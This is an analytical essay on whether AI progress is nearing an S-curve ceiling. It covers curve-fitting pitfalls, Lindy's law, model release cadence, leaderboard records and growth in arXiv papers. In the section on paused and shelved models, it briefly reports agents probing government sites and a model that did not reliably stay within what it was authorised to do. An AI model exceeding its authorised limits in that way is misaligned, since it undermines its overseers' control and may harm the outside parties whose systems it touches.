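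Predictions of when a peak will come have a mixed record even when a limit certainly exists, as it does for the amount of oil in the ground. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. His US prediction was close, since on Modis's curve conventional production reached its midpoint in 1976. But Sandberg and colleagues report that world production kept increasing despite a steady stream of predictions that its peak was imminent.

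Forecasters can also test a model by fitting it to part of the data and checking its forecasts against the rest. *A new logistic growth model applied to COVID-19 fatality data* (2021) fitted four models to the rising part of the first wave of deaths in four countries and compared their forecasts with what followed. Its own modified model gave reasonable forecasts in every case. The test was demanding because the data included countries well past their peak. While a curve is still rising, the data held back for the test also come from the rising part, where models with and without a ceiling make nearly the same forecasts. In the first table, someone who extended the exponential from time 1 to time 2 would miss by about 6% even if the true ceiling were 100, and would probably conclude that growth was not nearing a ceiling.

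A close fit cannot replace such a test. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* fitted logistic curves to French infection counts from March 2020. Every fit had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means a perfect match, yet the projections depended heavily on the last day included. Dropping days from the start of the outbreak changed them less than dropping recent ones. Logistic curves can also stop fitting after describing the data well for a long time. In the 1970s and 1980s, Cesare Marchetti drew logistic lines for the shares of coal, oil, gas and other energy sources that matched more than a century of data well. Modis shows that coal and natural gas had begun to deviate from their lines in the mid-1960s and never returned to them.

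The most useful check is to find the ceiling from evidence other than the growth data, because a forecaster who knows the ceiling can calculate the position on the curve directly. A COVID-19 study proposed a rule of thumb that predictions become reliable once the level passes a third of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the study greatly underestimated the ceilings, so the rule is safe only if the ceiling comes from independent evidence.

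Independent evidence about the ceiling of an S-curve often gives only an upper bound. A disease cannot infect more people than the population contains, but it usually infects fewer. In the simplest model, where everyone mixes at random, an epidemic starts to recede once half the population has been infected if each case initially infects two others, or two thirds if each case initially infects three. The spread of hybrid corn in Louisiana likewise stopped far short of the available acreage. Nobody has any independent figure for the ceiling on AI capability.

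Knowing the growth rate in advance should also help in estimating the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling of a curve from five noisy readings taken before its midpoint, and repeated this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1, and their estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. But they had assumed beforehand that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, and the true value is in the middle of that range, so some of the accuracy may come from that assumption.

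### Raw values and logarithms

The result of a fit also depends on how the forecaster measures error. The usual method, least squares, chooses the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors. If a curve misses by 10% at a level of 1 and again at a level of 100, the errors are 0.1 and 10, and after squaring, the second counts 10,000 times as much as the first. If the forecaster fits the logarithms of the values instead, the two errors count equally, because equal percentages are equal distances on a logarithmic scale. A fit to the raw values therefore depends mostly on the latest and largest ones, while a logarithmic fit also takes account of the earlier, smaller ones.

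Fitting a logistic curve to the raw values and fitting it to their logarithms can put the same technology on opposite sides of its midpoint. Suppose a quantity doubles every year from 1 to 64, and the eighth reading is 100 instead of 128. A curve fitted to the raw values has a ceiling of about 180, so the technology is at 56% of its ceiling and growth has begun to slow. A curve fitted to the logarithms has a ceiling of about 350, so the technology is at 29% and its fastest growth is still ahead. If the quantity is still growing exponentially and the last reading was just unusually low, both ceilings are wrong, and the one from the raw values is further off.

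A raw fit can also miss a slowdown. *Distinguishing logistic curves* plots a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, up to its midpoint, next to the exponential 0.51e^(0.69x). The two never differ by more than 0.02 over that stretch, so with a little noise a raw fit could not rule out endless growth. Four time units before the midpoint, however, the exponential is about 80% higher. That difference is obvious on a logarithmic scale if the early readings are accurate.

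Which method is better depends on the noise. Fitting the raw values works better if errors are roughly the same size in units at every level, and fitting logarithms works better if they are roughly the same percentage. Small early numbers are often the least reliable in percentage terms, in which case a logarithmic fit gives them too much weight. Neither method always gives the higher ceiling. In the doubling example, the emphasis on recent values lowers the ceiling, but in Modis's experience, weighting recent data more heavily usually raises it.

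The forecast also depends on whether the curve is fitted to a flow or to its running total. Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue. The first implies that quarterly revenue levels off at a steady amount, and the second that it eventually falls to zero. Both curves were fitted to the same data, so only a judgement about what kind of company Microsoft is could decide between them.

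### Solar power and the airspeed record

Solar power is the best-known case of a predicted levelling off that did not happen. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes projections for each energy source in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted successive projections for solar panels against actual installations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy’s Rapid Growth* (2017) describes an early version of the plot, which used 13 outlooks. According to Hoekstra, every outlook since 2002 had assumed that the sector "would hardly grow or even contract".

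*A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, by Koomey, explains that the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest figures and then projected that annual solar installations would stay at about that level. Constant installations mean that total capacity rises in a straight line, so each outlook in effect placed the steepest part of the curve in the present. The 2018 outlook went further, projecting that annual additions would decline until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The IEA was not fitting logistic curves, so curve-fitting software is not the only reason forecasts place the turning point in the present.

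The IEA's five-year forecasts for renewable energy as a whole had the same shape. Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed* found that they consistently showed growth dropping in the first year and then holding steady, while actual growth had increased in every year of the previous decade. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* later reported that the IEA's 2022 forecast for renewable growth was 76% higher than its 2020 forecast, which the agency attributed to the energy crisis and new policies.

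Those reasons are only a limited defence of the earlier figures. The IEA's scenarios depend on assumptions about policy, and governments later did more than the scenarios assumed. But pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a later study of every outlook from 1993 to 2022, which found that even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated the growth of renewables, especially solar. The study also found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. The IEA could therefore forecast a large, slow-moving total and still misjudge a small, fast-growing part of it.

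The airspeed record shows that extending a trend can fail just as badly. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the record to three or four generations of engines, starting with propellers and turbojets. Each improved until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, where it still stands. A forecaster who predicted a ceiling whenever one type of engine matured would have been wrong every time except the last, but anyone who has kept extending the trend since then has also been wrong.

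According to the essay, the last limit was partly economic, because nobody had enough reason to pay for another generation. An engineer could have estimated the top speed of the existing engines, but would have needed some knowledge of budgets and regulation to foresee that no successor would come. The speed record contained no information about the engines' limits or about budgets and regulation.

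In the essay, the blogger Scott Alexander chose solar power as an example of forecasters predicting a levelling off too early. His other examples are the United Nations' repeated projections that declines in countries' birth rates would ease, and a curve fitted to METR's time horizons. He was looking for mistakes of this kind, so his list does not show how common they are compared with the opposite mistake.

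### How long an unexplained trend should last

Alexander's essay, published in May 2026, also proposes using Lindy's law when nobody understands a process well enough to model it. Under this rule, a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. In his example, a visitor reads on a sign that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, so another eruption within the hour is quite likely. If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, one within the hour is very unlikely, because the visitor would have to arrive by chance at the very end of a very long interval.

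The calculation behind this is short. Suppose a trend has lasted a years so far and will last T years in total, and the observer arrives at a random moment in its life. The fraction already over, a/T, is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next x years if T is less than a + x, which means that a/T is greater than a/(a + x). The chance of that is

1 − a/(a + x)

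Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, when developers began to scale up their models, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The chance that it lasts at least another seven years is one half. Seven years is therefore the median remaining duration, though he calls it the average. The average is infinite under this formula because very long durations are likely enough to make it so.

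Alexander asks anyone who predicts an imminent plateau either to present a model of what drives AI progress or to explain why they do not start from Lindy's law. He adds that forecasters who do model the inputs expect that developers can keep scaling at the current rate for another few years.

The weak point in his argument is the assumption that people ask at a random moment. They ask how long AI progress will last because it has become fast and important, which may happen at a typical stage of a trend. The rule overstates the time left if people usually start asking late, and understates it if they ask as soon as growth takes off. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a close relative of the rule, the physicist J. Richard Gott's "Copernican principle", and advise caution, citing critiques by Carlton Caves. They also warn against applying it to levels instead of dates. An S-curve is near zero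 or near its ceiling most of the time, so it is least likely to be found halfway up.

Knowledge of the underlying process, where available, should override the rule. On Modis's curve, US oil production had been falling for about 32 years by 2008, so the formula gave a 6% chance that the decline would end within two years. The decline ended almost immediately. Events with a 6% chance do happen, but an engineer who had followed the development of fracking would have had reason to estimate a much higher chance.

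The result also depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander writes that a trend's age should be counted from the last time the trend changed shape. If the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 was such a change, the present trend was only about two years old in the autumn of 2026. The table gives the chance that the trend ends within two years and within five years for three starting dates, with ages counted to 2026. The earliest is 2018, when OpenAI released GPT-1, an early language model that Alexander misdates to 2017.

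| Start of the trend | Age in years | Ends within two years | Ends within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, GPT-1 | 8 | 20% | 38% |
| 2019, start of scaling | 7 | 22% | 42% |
| Late 2024, reasoning models | 2 | 50% | 71% |

So the same rule gives odds of about one in five or one in two, depending on which event counts as the beginning. Someone who wants a short forecast can always get one by treating a recent innovation as the start of a new trend.

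The best defence of Alexander is that the dates apply to different questions. If reasoning models sped up progress, late 2024 is the date to count from when estimating how long the faster pace will last. When that pace ends, progress could return to its earlier rate, and capability would keep improving. For estimating when improvement will stop, the count starts from when capability last stood still, and a later speed-up does not restart it. On this view, one can consistently give even odds that the recent pace ends within two years and only a 22% chance that progress itself ends in that time.

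The reply works only if the older trend was still going when reasoning models appeared. The October 2024 Fortune commentary argued that large language models were already near the top of their S-curve. If that was right, reasoning models began a new curve just as the old one was flattening, and two years is the better estimate of the trend's age. Lindy's law cannot settle this because it takes the trend's age as given. Settling it requires measurements of capability from before and after late 2024.

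## How often AI models are released

Berjikly counts more than 250 models released by AI companies in the first three months of 2026. Epoch AI gives capability scores to 17 models from the same quarter, and only two of them set a record. In the previous quarter, people uploaded 332,000 models to Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish one. Berjikly does not explain his figure, but most of the difference must come from what each source counts as a model. That choice also affects the trend, since one common count has fallen by a fifth since 2023 while another has more than tripled.

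### Notable models and uploads

Epoch AI keeps a hand-picked list of notable models that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or attracted many citations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts the models on this list by year. It also reports quarterly uploads to Hugging Face, which add up to the yearly figures below.

| Year | Notable models | Models uploaded to Hugging Face |
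|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | – |
| 2022 | 91 | 71,000 |
| 2023 | 119 | 321,000 |
| 2024 | 98 | 751,000 |
| 2025 | 95 | 1,181,000 |

The number of notable models peaked in 2023. If their running total followed a logistic curve, that peak would mark its midpoint.

The peak is weak evidence for that. The yearly number also fell in 2018, from 55 to 37, and in 2020, from 68 to 50, and each time it reached a new high the following year. The latest fall, from 98 to 95, is only three models, and Epoch AI keeps adding older models to the list. Stanford HAI used a copy dated 12 February 2026, when models from late 2025 had had only weeks to be cited. The counts for the most recent years are therefore the most likely to rise.

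A few companies also have a large effect on the total. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of the 95 notable models in 2025, while universities working alone produced one. If OpenAI had released four more, the total would have risen that year instead of falling.

Growth in yearly uploads to Hugging Face slowed from 134% in 2024 to 57% in 2025, although the number rose by about 430,000 in both years. A logistic curve produces equal increases on either side of its midpoint. Fitting one to the 2023–2025 figures gives a ceiling of about 1.5 million uploads a year, with 2025 at 79% of that ceiling. But if the 2025 figure had been 10% higher, the ceiling would be almost 2 million, and 2025 would be at 66% of it. A straight line, which has no ceiling, fits the three figures just as well.

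Quarterly uploads vary too much to show whether growth is in the steep phase of an S-curve. They fell from 260,000 to 217,000 at the end of 2024 and from 295,000 to 257,000 in the third quarter of 2025, but reached a record in the next quarter both times.

Most uploads have little to do with frontier development. Many are adapted or compressed copies of other people's models, and very few uploads get heavy use. Stanford HAI cites data up to August 2025 in which the 200 most downloaded models of each week accounted for about half of all downloads. The number of uploads mainly reflects how many people are working with AI models, so it measures AI's spread among developers more than technical progress.

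### Intervals between flagship models

A narrower count includes only flagships, the models that developers present as their best. Segreto dated 67 flagship releases by seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026. He left out image and video models and counted models launched on the same day as one release. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. If the trend continued, the industry would release a flagship every day by about 2030, though Segreto doubts that it will.

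Counting several developers together shortens the average gap between releases, even if none of them speeds up. If each of seven developers releases a flagship every 56 days, the industry releases one every 8 days. The arrival of new developers, which Segreto emphasises, explains why the industry's average gap is so short, but less of its recent fall. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic's average gap shrank from 116 days to 29 and OpenAI's from 103 to 35. At those rates, the two companies went from about 7 flagships a year to 23, while the whole industry went from 13 to 46. So about half of the additional releases came from two companies that had been competing since 2023, and new entrants can account for at most the other half.

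His list may also be incomplete. He writes that Meta had released no frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and an update on 9 July. He may have left Muse Spark out because it scored below the leading models, but then it is unclear why he included weaker models from other developers.

Following one series of models at a time avoids some of these problems. The next table uses the release dates in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The date for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 3 September, comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models.

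| Series | Days between successive models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, from GPT-5 (August 2025) to GPT-6 Astra | 98, 28, 56, 28, 49, 77, 56 |
| Anthropic, from Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) to Opus 5 | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57 |
| Google, from Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) to 3.1 Pro | 232, 93 |
| Moonshot, from Kimi K2 (July 2025) to K3 | 117, 82, 83, 53, 34 |

Only Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has fairly steadily shortened the intervals between its releases. Anthropic's intervals were shorter in mid-2026 than in 2025. OpenAI's shortest intervals, of 28 days, ended in December 2025 and March 2026, and its later intervals were longer. By mid-August, 175 days after releasing Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google had not released another Pro model, although it had released three new versions of Flash, its smaller and faster model.

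These results still depend on how one defines a series. Anthropic's Opus models came out 71 days apart on average. If the series also includes its Sonnet, Haiku and Fable models, the average for the same period is 39 days.

AI companies launched another cluster of models in the autumn. On 29 October, Zvi reported in his weekly AI newsletter (*AI #192*) that Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon only two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon. Nobody outside Google could use Carbon yet, so its release date depends on whether one counts the announcement or the first day of access. Zvi reported in *AI #195* that by 19 November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google had two further models called Hydrogen and Neon. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore came out at most 77 days after GPT-6 Astra, which is no faster than OpenAI's pace in the summer. In *AI #197*,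 in early December, Zvi still described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

### Changes of lead

A stricter method counts only the models that take the lead. Epoch AI found that 17 models took the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between February 2024 and June 2026, and that they held it for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before them, while the longest lead since then was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* interprets this as a sign of fiercer competition, with more frequent but smaller jumps in capability than those of GPT-4 and the first reasoning models.

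Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score, however small, as a change of lead. It says it estimates all the scores together, so adding new models and benchmarks can change an old model's score. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions seven new benchmarks for the index in early July alone.

The shifts are large enough to change which model was leading. In Epoch AI's summer analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead of Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points. In the September data, Fable 5 is ahead by 0.8 points, which makes its release on 9 June a change of lead. Both editions contain 17 changes of lead after GPT-4, but the two sets differ because only the September one includes Fable 5's release.

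The September data also show that a burst of releases can do little to advance the frontier. When Epoch AI downloaded the scores on 1 September, no model in the table had overtaken Fable 5, which had led for 84 days, the longest lead since o1's. At least 20 other models in the table came out during that time, four of them on a single day in July.

The mismatch was even larger in 2023, the year with the most notable models. GPT-4 took the lead in March and kept it for the rest of the year, so the best score on the index did not change for more than nine months. The best score rose by 29 points in 2024 and 2025, when there were fewer notable models.

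### Number of releases and size of steps

Simple arithmetic connects the rate of releases with the rate of progress:

progress per year = releases per year × average gain per release

The equation is true by definition, because the average gain is the total gain divided by the number of releases. But it shows that more frequent releases mean faster progress only if the average gain does not shrink in proportion. Segreto makes the same point when he calls release frequency on its own "marketing noise".

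The table applies the equation to the 17 records in Epoch AI's September data. Each step is the gain over the previous record, in ECI points.

| Period | Records | Total gain | Average step | Median step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | 16.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 2025 | 7 | 12.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 January to 1 September 2026 | 4 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The number of records rose by 17% from 2024 to 2025, but the total gain fell by 25%. Judged by the number of records alone, progress would have seemed to be speeding up when it had slowed.

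However, the average for 2024 depends heavily on two reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini raised the record by 6.6 points in September and o1 raised it by another 6.0 in December. The other four steps that year averaged just under one point. That is why the median step rose in 2025 even though the average fell. Steps are now smaller than those two, but larger than the ones in the months before them.

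The result for 2026 depends on the day the count stops. The index rose at a rate of 17 points a year up to 9 June, when Fable 5 set the last record in the table, but only 11 points a year up to 1 September. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later, and Epoch AI gave it a score of 167 in a later edition. Including Astra brings 2026 to five records by 3 September, with a total gain of about 12 points and an average step of 2.4. Astra's step of about 4.5 points is uncertain because it compares scores from two editions, and Fable 5's score changed by 1.5 points between the summer and September editions.

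With so few records, a single model can change whether the steps appear to be shrinking. The average step in 2026 is close to that of 2024 if Astra is included, but well below it otherwise. Epoch AI fits a straight line of 14 points a year to the records of reasoning models since September 2024, which is a better summary than any one year's average.

The average step size also depends on what counts as a record. Four of the 17 steps were smaller than one point, well within the uncertainty of the scores. Counting only rises of at least one point leaves five records in 2024, five in 2025 and three in 2026 up to 1 September, with average steps of 3.3, 2.5 and 2.2 points. This barely changes the total gain, but progress seems to come in fewer, larger steps.

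At the other extreme, one could divide the gain of 7.4 points among all the models released between January and mid-August 2026. Epoch AI's table contains almost 60, which gives about an eighth of a point per model. Each of these averages depends on how releases are counted, so none is the true size of a step.

### Why releases can multiply without faster progress

Developers used to save their improvements for one large launch. They now also release intermediate versions, such as OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6, and Segreto believes this change explains part of the latest drop in the time between releases. A developer can make this change only once. To shorten the gaps much further, it would have to produce improvements faster, which could come from faster training or from AI that speeds up AI development.

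Many launches also include several sizes of the same model. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes called Sol, Terra and Luna, which scored 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2 on the ECI. Segreto's rule counts them as one release, while Epoch AI's table has three entries. Leaderboards can raise the count further by listing the same model at different settings. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained as a single model, at five levels of effort, with scores on its own index ranging from 43 to 57.

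Some releases bring improvements that capability scores don't measure. Berjikly's example is Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which appeared about five months after Claude Sonnet 4 and matched its performance at a third of the cost and twice the speed. Epoch AI also scores the two models similarly, at 143.0 for Haiku 4.5 and 142.3 for Sonnet 4. Haiku 4.5 was an advance for paying users, but it did not raise the best score, which was about 150 at the time.

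Speed can improve along with capability. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer. Astra scored 72.6% and needed about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and needed about 75. OpenAI produced these figures itself, using simulations of response times. If they are right, the increase in score understates how much more useful the new model is for such work.

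Developers have a commercial reason to release models often if customers switch quickly, and some evidence suggests that customers do. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, sells a service called AI Gateway that passes customers' requests to models from many developers. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* (Cawley, 2026) reports Vercel's findings that AI models have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old.

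If the half-life is the time a model takes to lose half its traffic, a model keeps a quarter of its traffic after twelve weeks and less than 1% after a year. With a steady stream of new models, a little over 60% of traffic would then go to models less than two months old, so the two findings are consistent. They also suggest why a developer would not want to wait a year between releases, even if waiting would allow a larger improvement.

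Vercel's customers are probably not typical users. A gateway makes it easy to change models, so it attracts people who expect to change them. Vercel also benefits when others believe that frequent switching is normal. Endigest's *AI Gateway production index*, a summary of an earlier Vercel report, says that the data covers more than 200,000 teams and that large ones use at least 35 different models. A company that has built one model into its software and tested it carefully may switch much less often. Some switching may also be involuntary, because developers eventually retire old models and their remaining users have to move.

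Even if Vercel's finding holds more widely, it describes existing users replacing one model with another, a form of repeat demand that the Bass model leaves out.

### Restricted, paused and shelved models

A falling count can be just as misleading, because developers sometimes decide not to release a finished model. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos at cyberattacks, or slightly worse, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), but OpenAI released a version of it with safeguards. A count of public releases therefore includes GPT-5.5 but not Mythos. Epoch AI's summer data include an early version of Mythos but no ECI score for it.

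A release date can also depend on people outside the company. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reported in July that the US government had cleared GPT-5.6 for release. The model appeared 77 days after GPT-5.5, a longer wait than for any of the four models before it. Nobody has shown that the clearance caused the longer wait, but if governments review more models, release dates will be a weaker guide to when developers finished their work. Companies can also release a model in stages. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first and said it planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

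OpenAI interrupted its work several times in the second half of 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI paused training again in late September, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

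A training pause and a shelved release both lower the count of releases, but a pause delays the improvement itself, while a shelved model may already contain an improvement that outsiders cannot see. Neither kind of missing release shows that the technology is approaching its ceiling. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it could not rely on the model's behaviour, and that reason doesn't indicate whether further gains in capability were becoming harder.

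OpenAI soon resumed its releases, with GPT-6.1 Terra out by the end of October and GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in the middle of October, OpenAI's flagship releases would have been separated by two intervals of five or six weeks instead of one of up to eleven. One decision not to release a model could therefore explain the whole apparent slowdown in OpenAI's flagship releases that autumn.

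GPT-6.2 Astra also shows that a resumed release schedule can do little to advance the frontier. According to Zvi, it matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI and was three points behind it on Artificial Analysis's index. Zvi later judged it more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. If Fable 5.2 already held the record, GPT-6.2 Astra increased the number of releases without raising the best score.

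OpenAI has since proposed a measure that does not depend on releases. According to Zvi, in *AI #196*, the company published figures on how its models' perplexity after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, has improved over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower values are better. OpenAI called on other developers to publish their figures and suggested using them to help pace AI development. The figures could include models a company never releases, though outsiders would have to trust the company's own measurements. They would also miss gains from later training, which accounts for much of the improvement in reasoning models.

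## How fast the number of AI papers grows

Researchers publish more AI papers every year by almost any count, but the time a count takes to double ranges from under two years to more than eleven. Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 AI publications for 2013 and 258,000 for 2024. Other counts cover only the leading conferences, where much of the newest AI research appears. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,206 papers at five of them in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) used a slightly different set of five and counted 2,445 accepted papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025. Submissions to one conference, ICLR, grew 24-fold between 2017 and 2025, according to *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026).

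The most recent figures come from arXiv, a website where researchers post preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (Contaldi, 2026) tracks monthly arXiv submissions by subject. The table includes three arXiv categories: cs.AI (AI in general), cs.LG (machine learning) and cs.CL (research on language). Each growth rate is the change in submissions from January to September 2025 to the same months of 2026.

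| What is counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications in Stanford HAI's index | 2013–2024 | 8.8% | 8.2 |
| The same | 2023–2024 | 6.3% | 11.3 |
| Papers at AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS | 2014–2024 | 26% | 3.0 |
| Papers at ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2017–2025 | 30% | 2.7 |
| The same | 2024–2025 | 38% | 2.2 |
| Submissions to ICLR | 2017–2025 | 49% | 1.7 |
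| arXiv, cs.AI | 2025–2026 | 43% | 1.9 |
| arXiv, cs.LG | 2025–2026 | 25% | 3.1 |
| arXiv, cs.CL | 2025–2026 | 19% | 3.9 |

On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls from the start. Stanford HAI's count is consistent with this, since its latest growth was below its average. Growth at the second set of conferences instead rose from 19% in 2024 to 38% in 2025, though one fast year may be a fluctuation. Yearly growth at these conferences has ranged from 11% to 50% since 2017. At ACL, the main conference on language, the number of papers fell by 12% in 2024 and then rose by 65% in 2025.

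### Why the counts disagree

Stanford HAI's count is the broadest. It uses software to pick out AI papers from the English-language records in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. About 124,000 of the 2024 publications were journal articles, many of them in journals that few AI developers read. Conference papers fell from 36.6% of the total in 2013 to 23.8% in 2024, even as the conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied grew tenfold. The leading conferences therefore grew much faster than AI conferences in general, and counting only them overstates the growth of the field. The tenfold figure is also slightly too high because IJCAI did not take place in 2014.

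The number of papers a conference accepts depends on its organisers as well as on researchers. ICLR's submissions grew 24-fold from 2017 to 2025, while its accepted papers grew 19-fold, so the conference became more selective. Submissions are closer to what researchers produce, but authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference, so adding up submissions to several conferences counts some papers more than once.

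Timing explains another part of the gap. Stanford HAI's figures stop in 2024, before the fastest growth on arXiv. Catalogues also take time to add new papers. Li and colleagues end some of their comparisons in 2023 because DBLP, a catalogue of computer science publications, was still adding papers from later years.

Some of arXiv's growth comes from researchers who would have published anyway and now also post their papers there. From 2010 to 2023, the yearly number of computer science papers on arXiv grew 12.3-fold, doubling about every three and a half years, while the number of formal publications in DBLP only doubled. Over the same period, the share of DBLP authors with a preprint on arXiv rose by 25 percentage points. This source of growth will run out once nearly all researchers post preprints, whatever happens to AI.

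Counts for a single arXiv category can also mislead, because a paper can be listed in several. If more machine-learning papers are also listed under cs.AI, that category grows even if nobody writes another paper. The news site The Insider reports that cs.AI grew more than sixfold in two years, but Contaldi's growth rates, which cover every paper listed in the category, imply that it doubled. The larger figure may include only papers with cs.AI as their main category, and authors or moderators may now choose it as the main category more often.

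Individual categories can be misleading evidence of where AI papers are on an S-curve. From January 2022 to November 2025, cs.CL grew by 44% a year, and its growth has since fallen to 19%. If its monthly count followed a logistic curve, and the earlier rate were the growth rate far below the ceiling, the count would now be at about 52% of that ceiling. The same calculation puts cs.AI, which slowed only from 47% to 43%, at about 7% of its ceiling. Many papers on language models could be listed in either category or both, so it is hard to believe that one is past its midpoint while the other has not reached its steep phase. Some research on language has probably moved to other categories. Khanbayov and Kurban found that large language models had become one of the ten most common topics even at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

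### The surge of 2026

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and a record 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Anyone who used arXiv's total as a sign of the state of AI research would conclude that the field had taken off.

Contaldi tested this by looking for the months in which growth changed and then comparing fields. An exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so he modelled the logarithm of the monthly count N as a line that can bend:

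ln N(t) = a + bt + c₁(t − τ₁)₊ + c₂(t − τ₂)₊ + … + calendar effects

The slope b is the growth rate at the start. Each bracket is zero until the date τ and then grows with time, so c₁ is the change in the growth rate at the first bend, c₂ the change at the second, and so on. The calendar effects allow for busy and quiet months and for the number of weekdays in each month. He also placed fixed bends in April 2020 and April 2021 to account for the pandemic's effects.

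More bends always fit the data better, so he needed a rule for when to stop. He used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + p ln n

In this formula, n is the number of months, RSS is the sum of the squared errors, and p is the number of parameters. A lower BIC is better. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second rises with every parameter. With about 200 months of data, an additional parameter has to cut RSS by about 2.6% to lower the BIC. Contaldi tried every possible month for a bend and kept the dates with the lowest BIC.

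The first new bend lowered the BIC by 83 and the second by another 41. A third raised it, wherever it was placed between January 2023 and November 2025. In the model with two bends, growth sped up in mid-2022 and again between December 2025 and February 2026. He considers the later date more reliable because the earlier one coincides with arXiv's recovery from a dip after the pandemic.

AI research and related fields produced the first acceleration, and the second came mostly from other fields. Until late 2025, papers without a computer science listing kept growing by about 8% a year, close to arXiv's historical rate, while computer science papers grew by 24%. The next table compares growth in several fields with each field's own trend. Its figures for fields outside computer science exclude papers that also have a computer science listing.

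| Field | Trend per year, 2022–2025 | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 | Distance from trend since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cs.AI | 46.6% | 40.5% | 42.7% | −4.9% |
| cs.CL | 44.1% | 21.0% | 19.2% | −21.0% |
| All computer science | 24.2% | 23.9% | 33.0% | +5.5% |
| Mathematics | 7.3% | 6.1% | 43.6% | +26.5% |
| Statistics | 10.0% | 15.1% | 38.3% | +26.1% |
| Particle physics, theory | 4.6% | 4.3% | 21.6% | +14.5% |
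| Particle physics, experiment | 1.7% | 13.8% | 10.6% | +14.6% |
| Quantitative biology | 13.9% | 19.7% | −3.4% | −12.0% |

Mathematics changed the most, with September submissions rising from 3,945 in 2025 to 8,203 in 2026. Contaldi links the surge to AI models that can work on their own for long stretches, which developers released in late 2025, two to four months before growth changed. Earlier models, which mainly answered questions in conversation, were not followed by a similar surge outside computer science. The surge is also largest in fields where researchers can work entirely at a desk, and it came with a shift towards working alone. Single-author papers rose by 70% in mathematics and 71% in condensed matter physics. In quantitative biology they rose by 44% even though total output fell.

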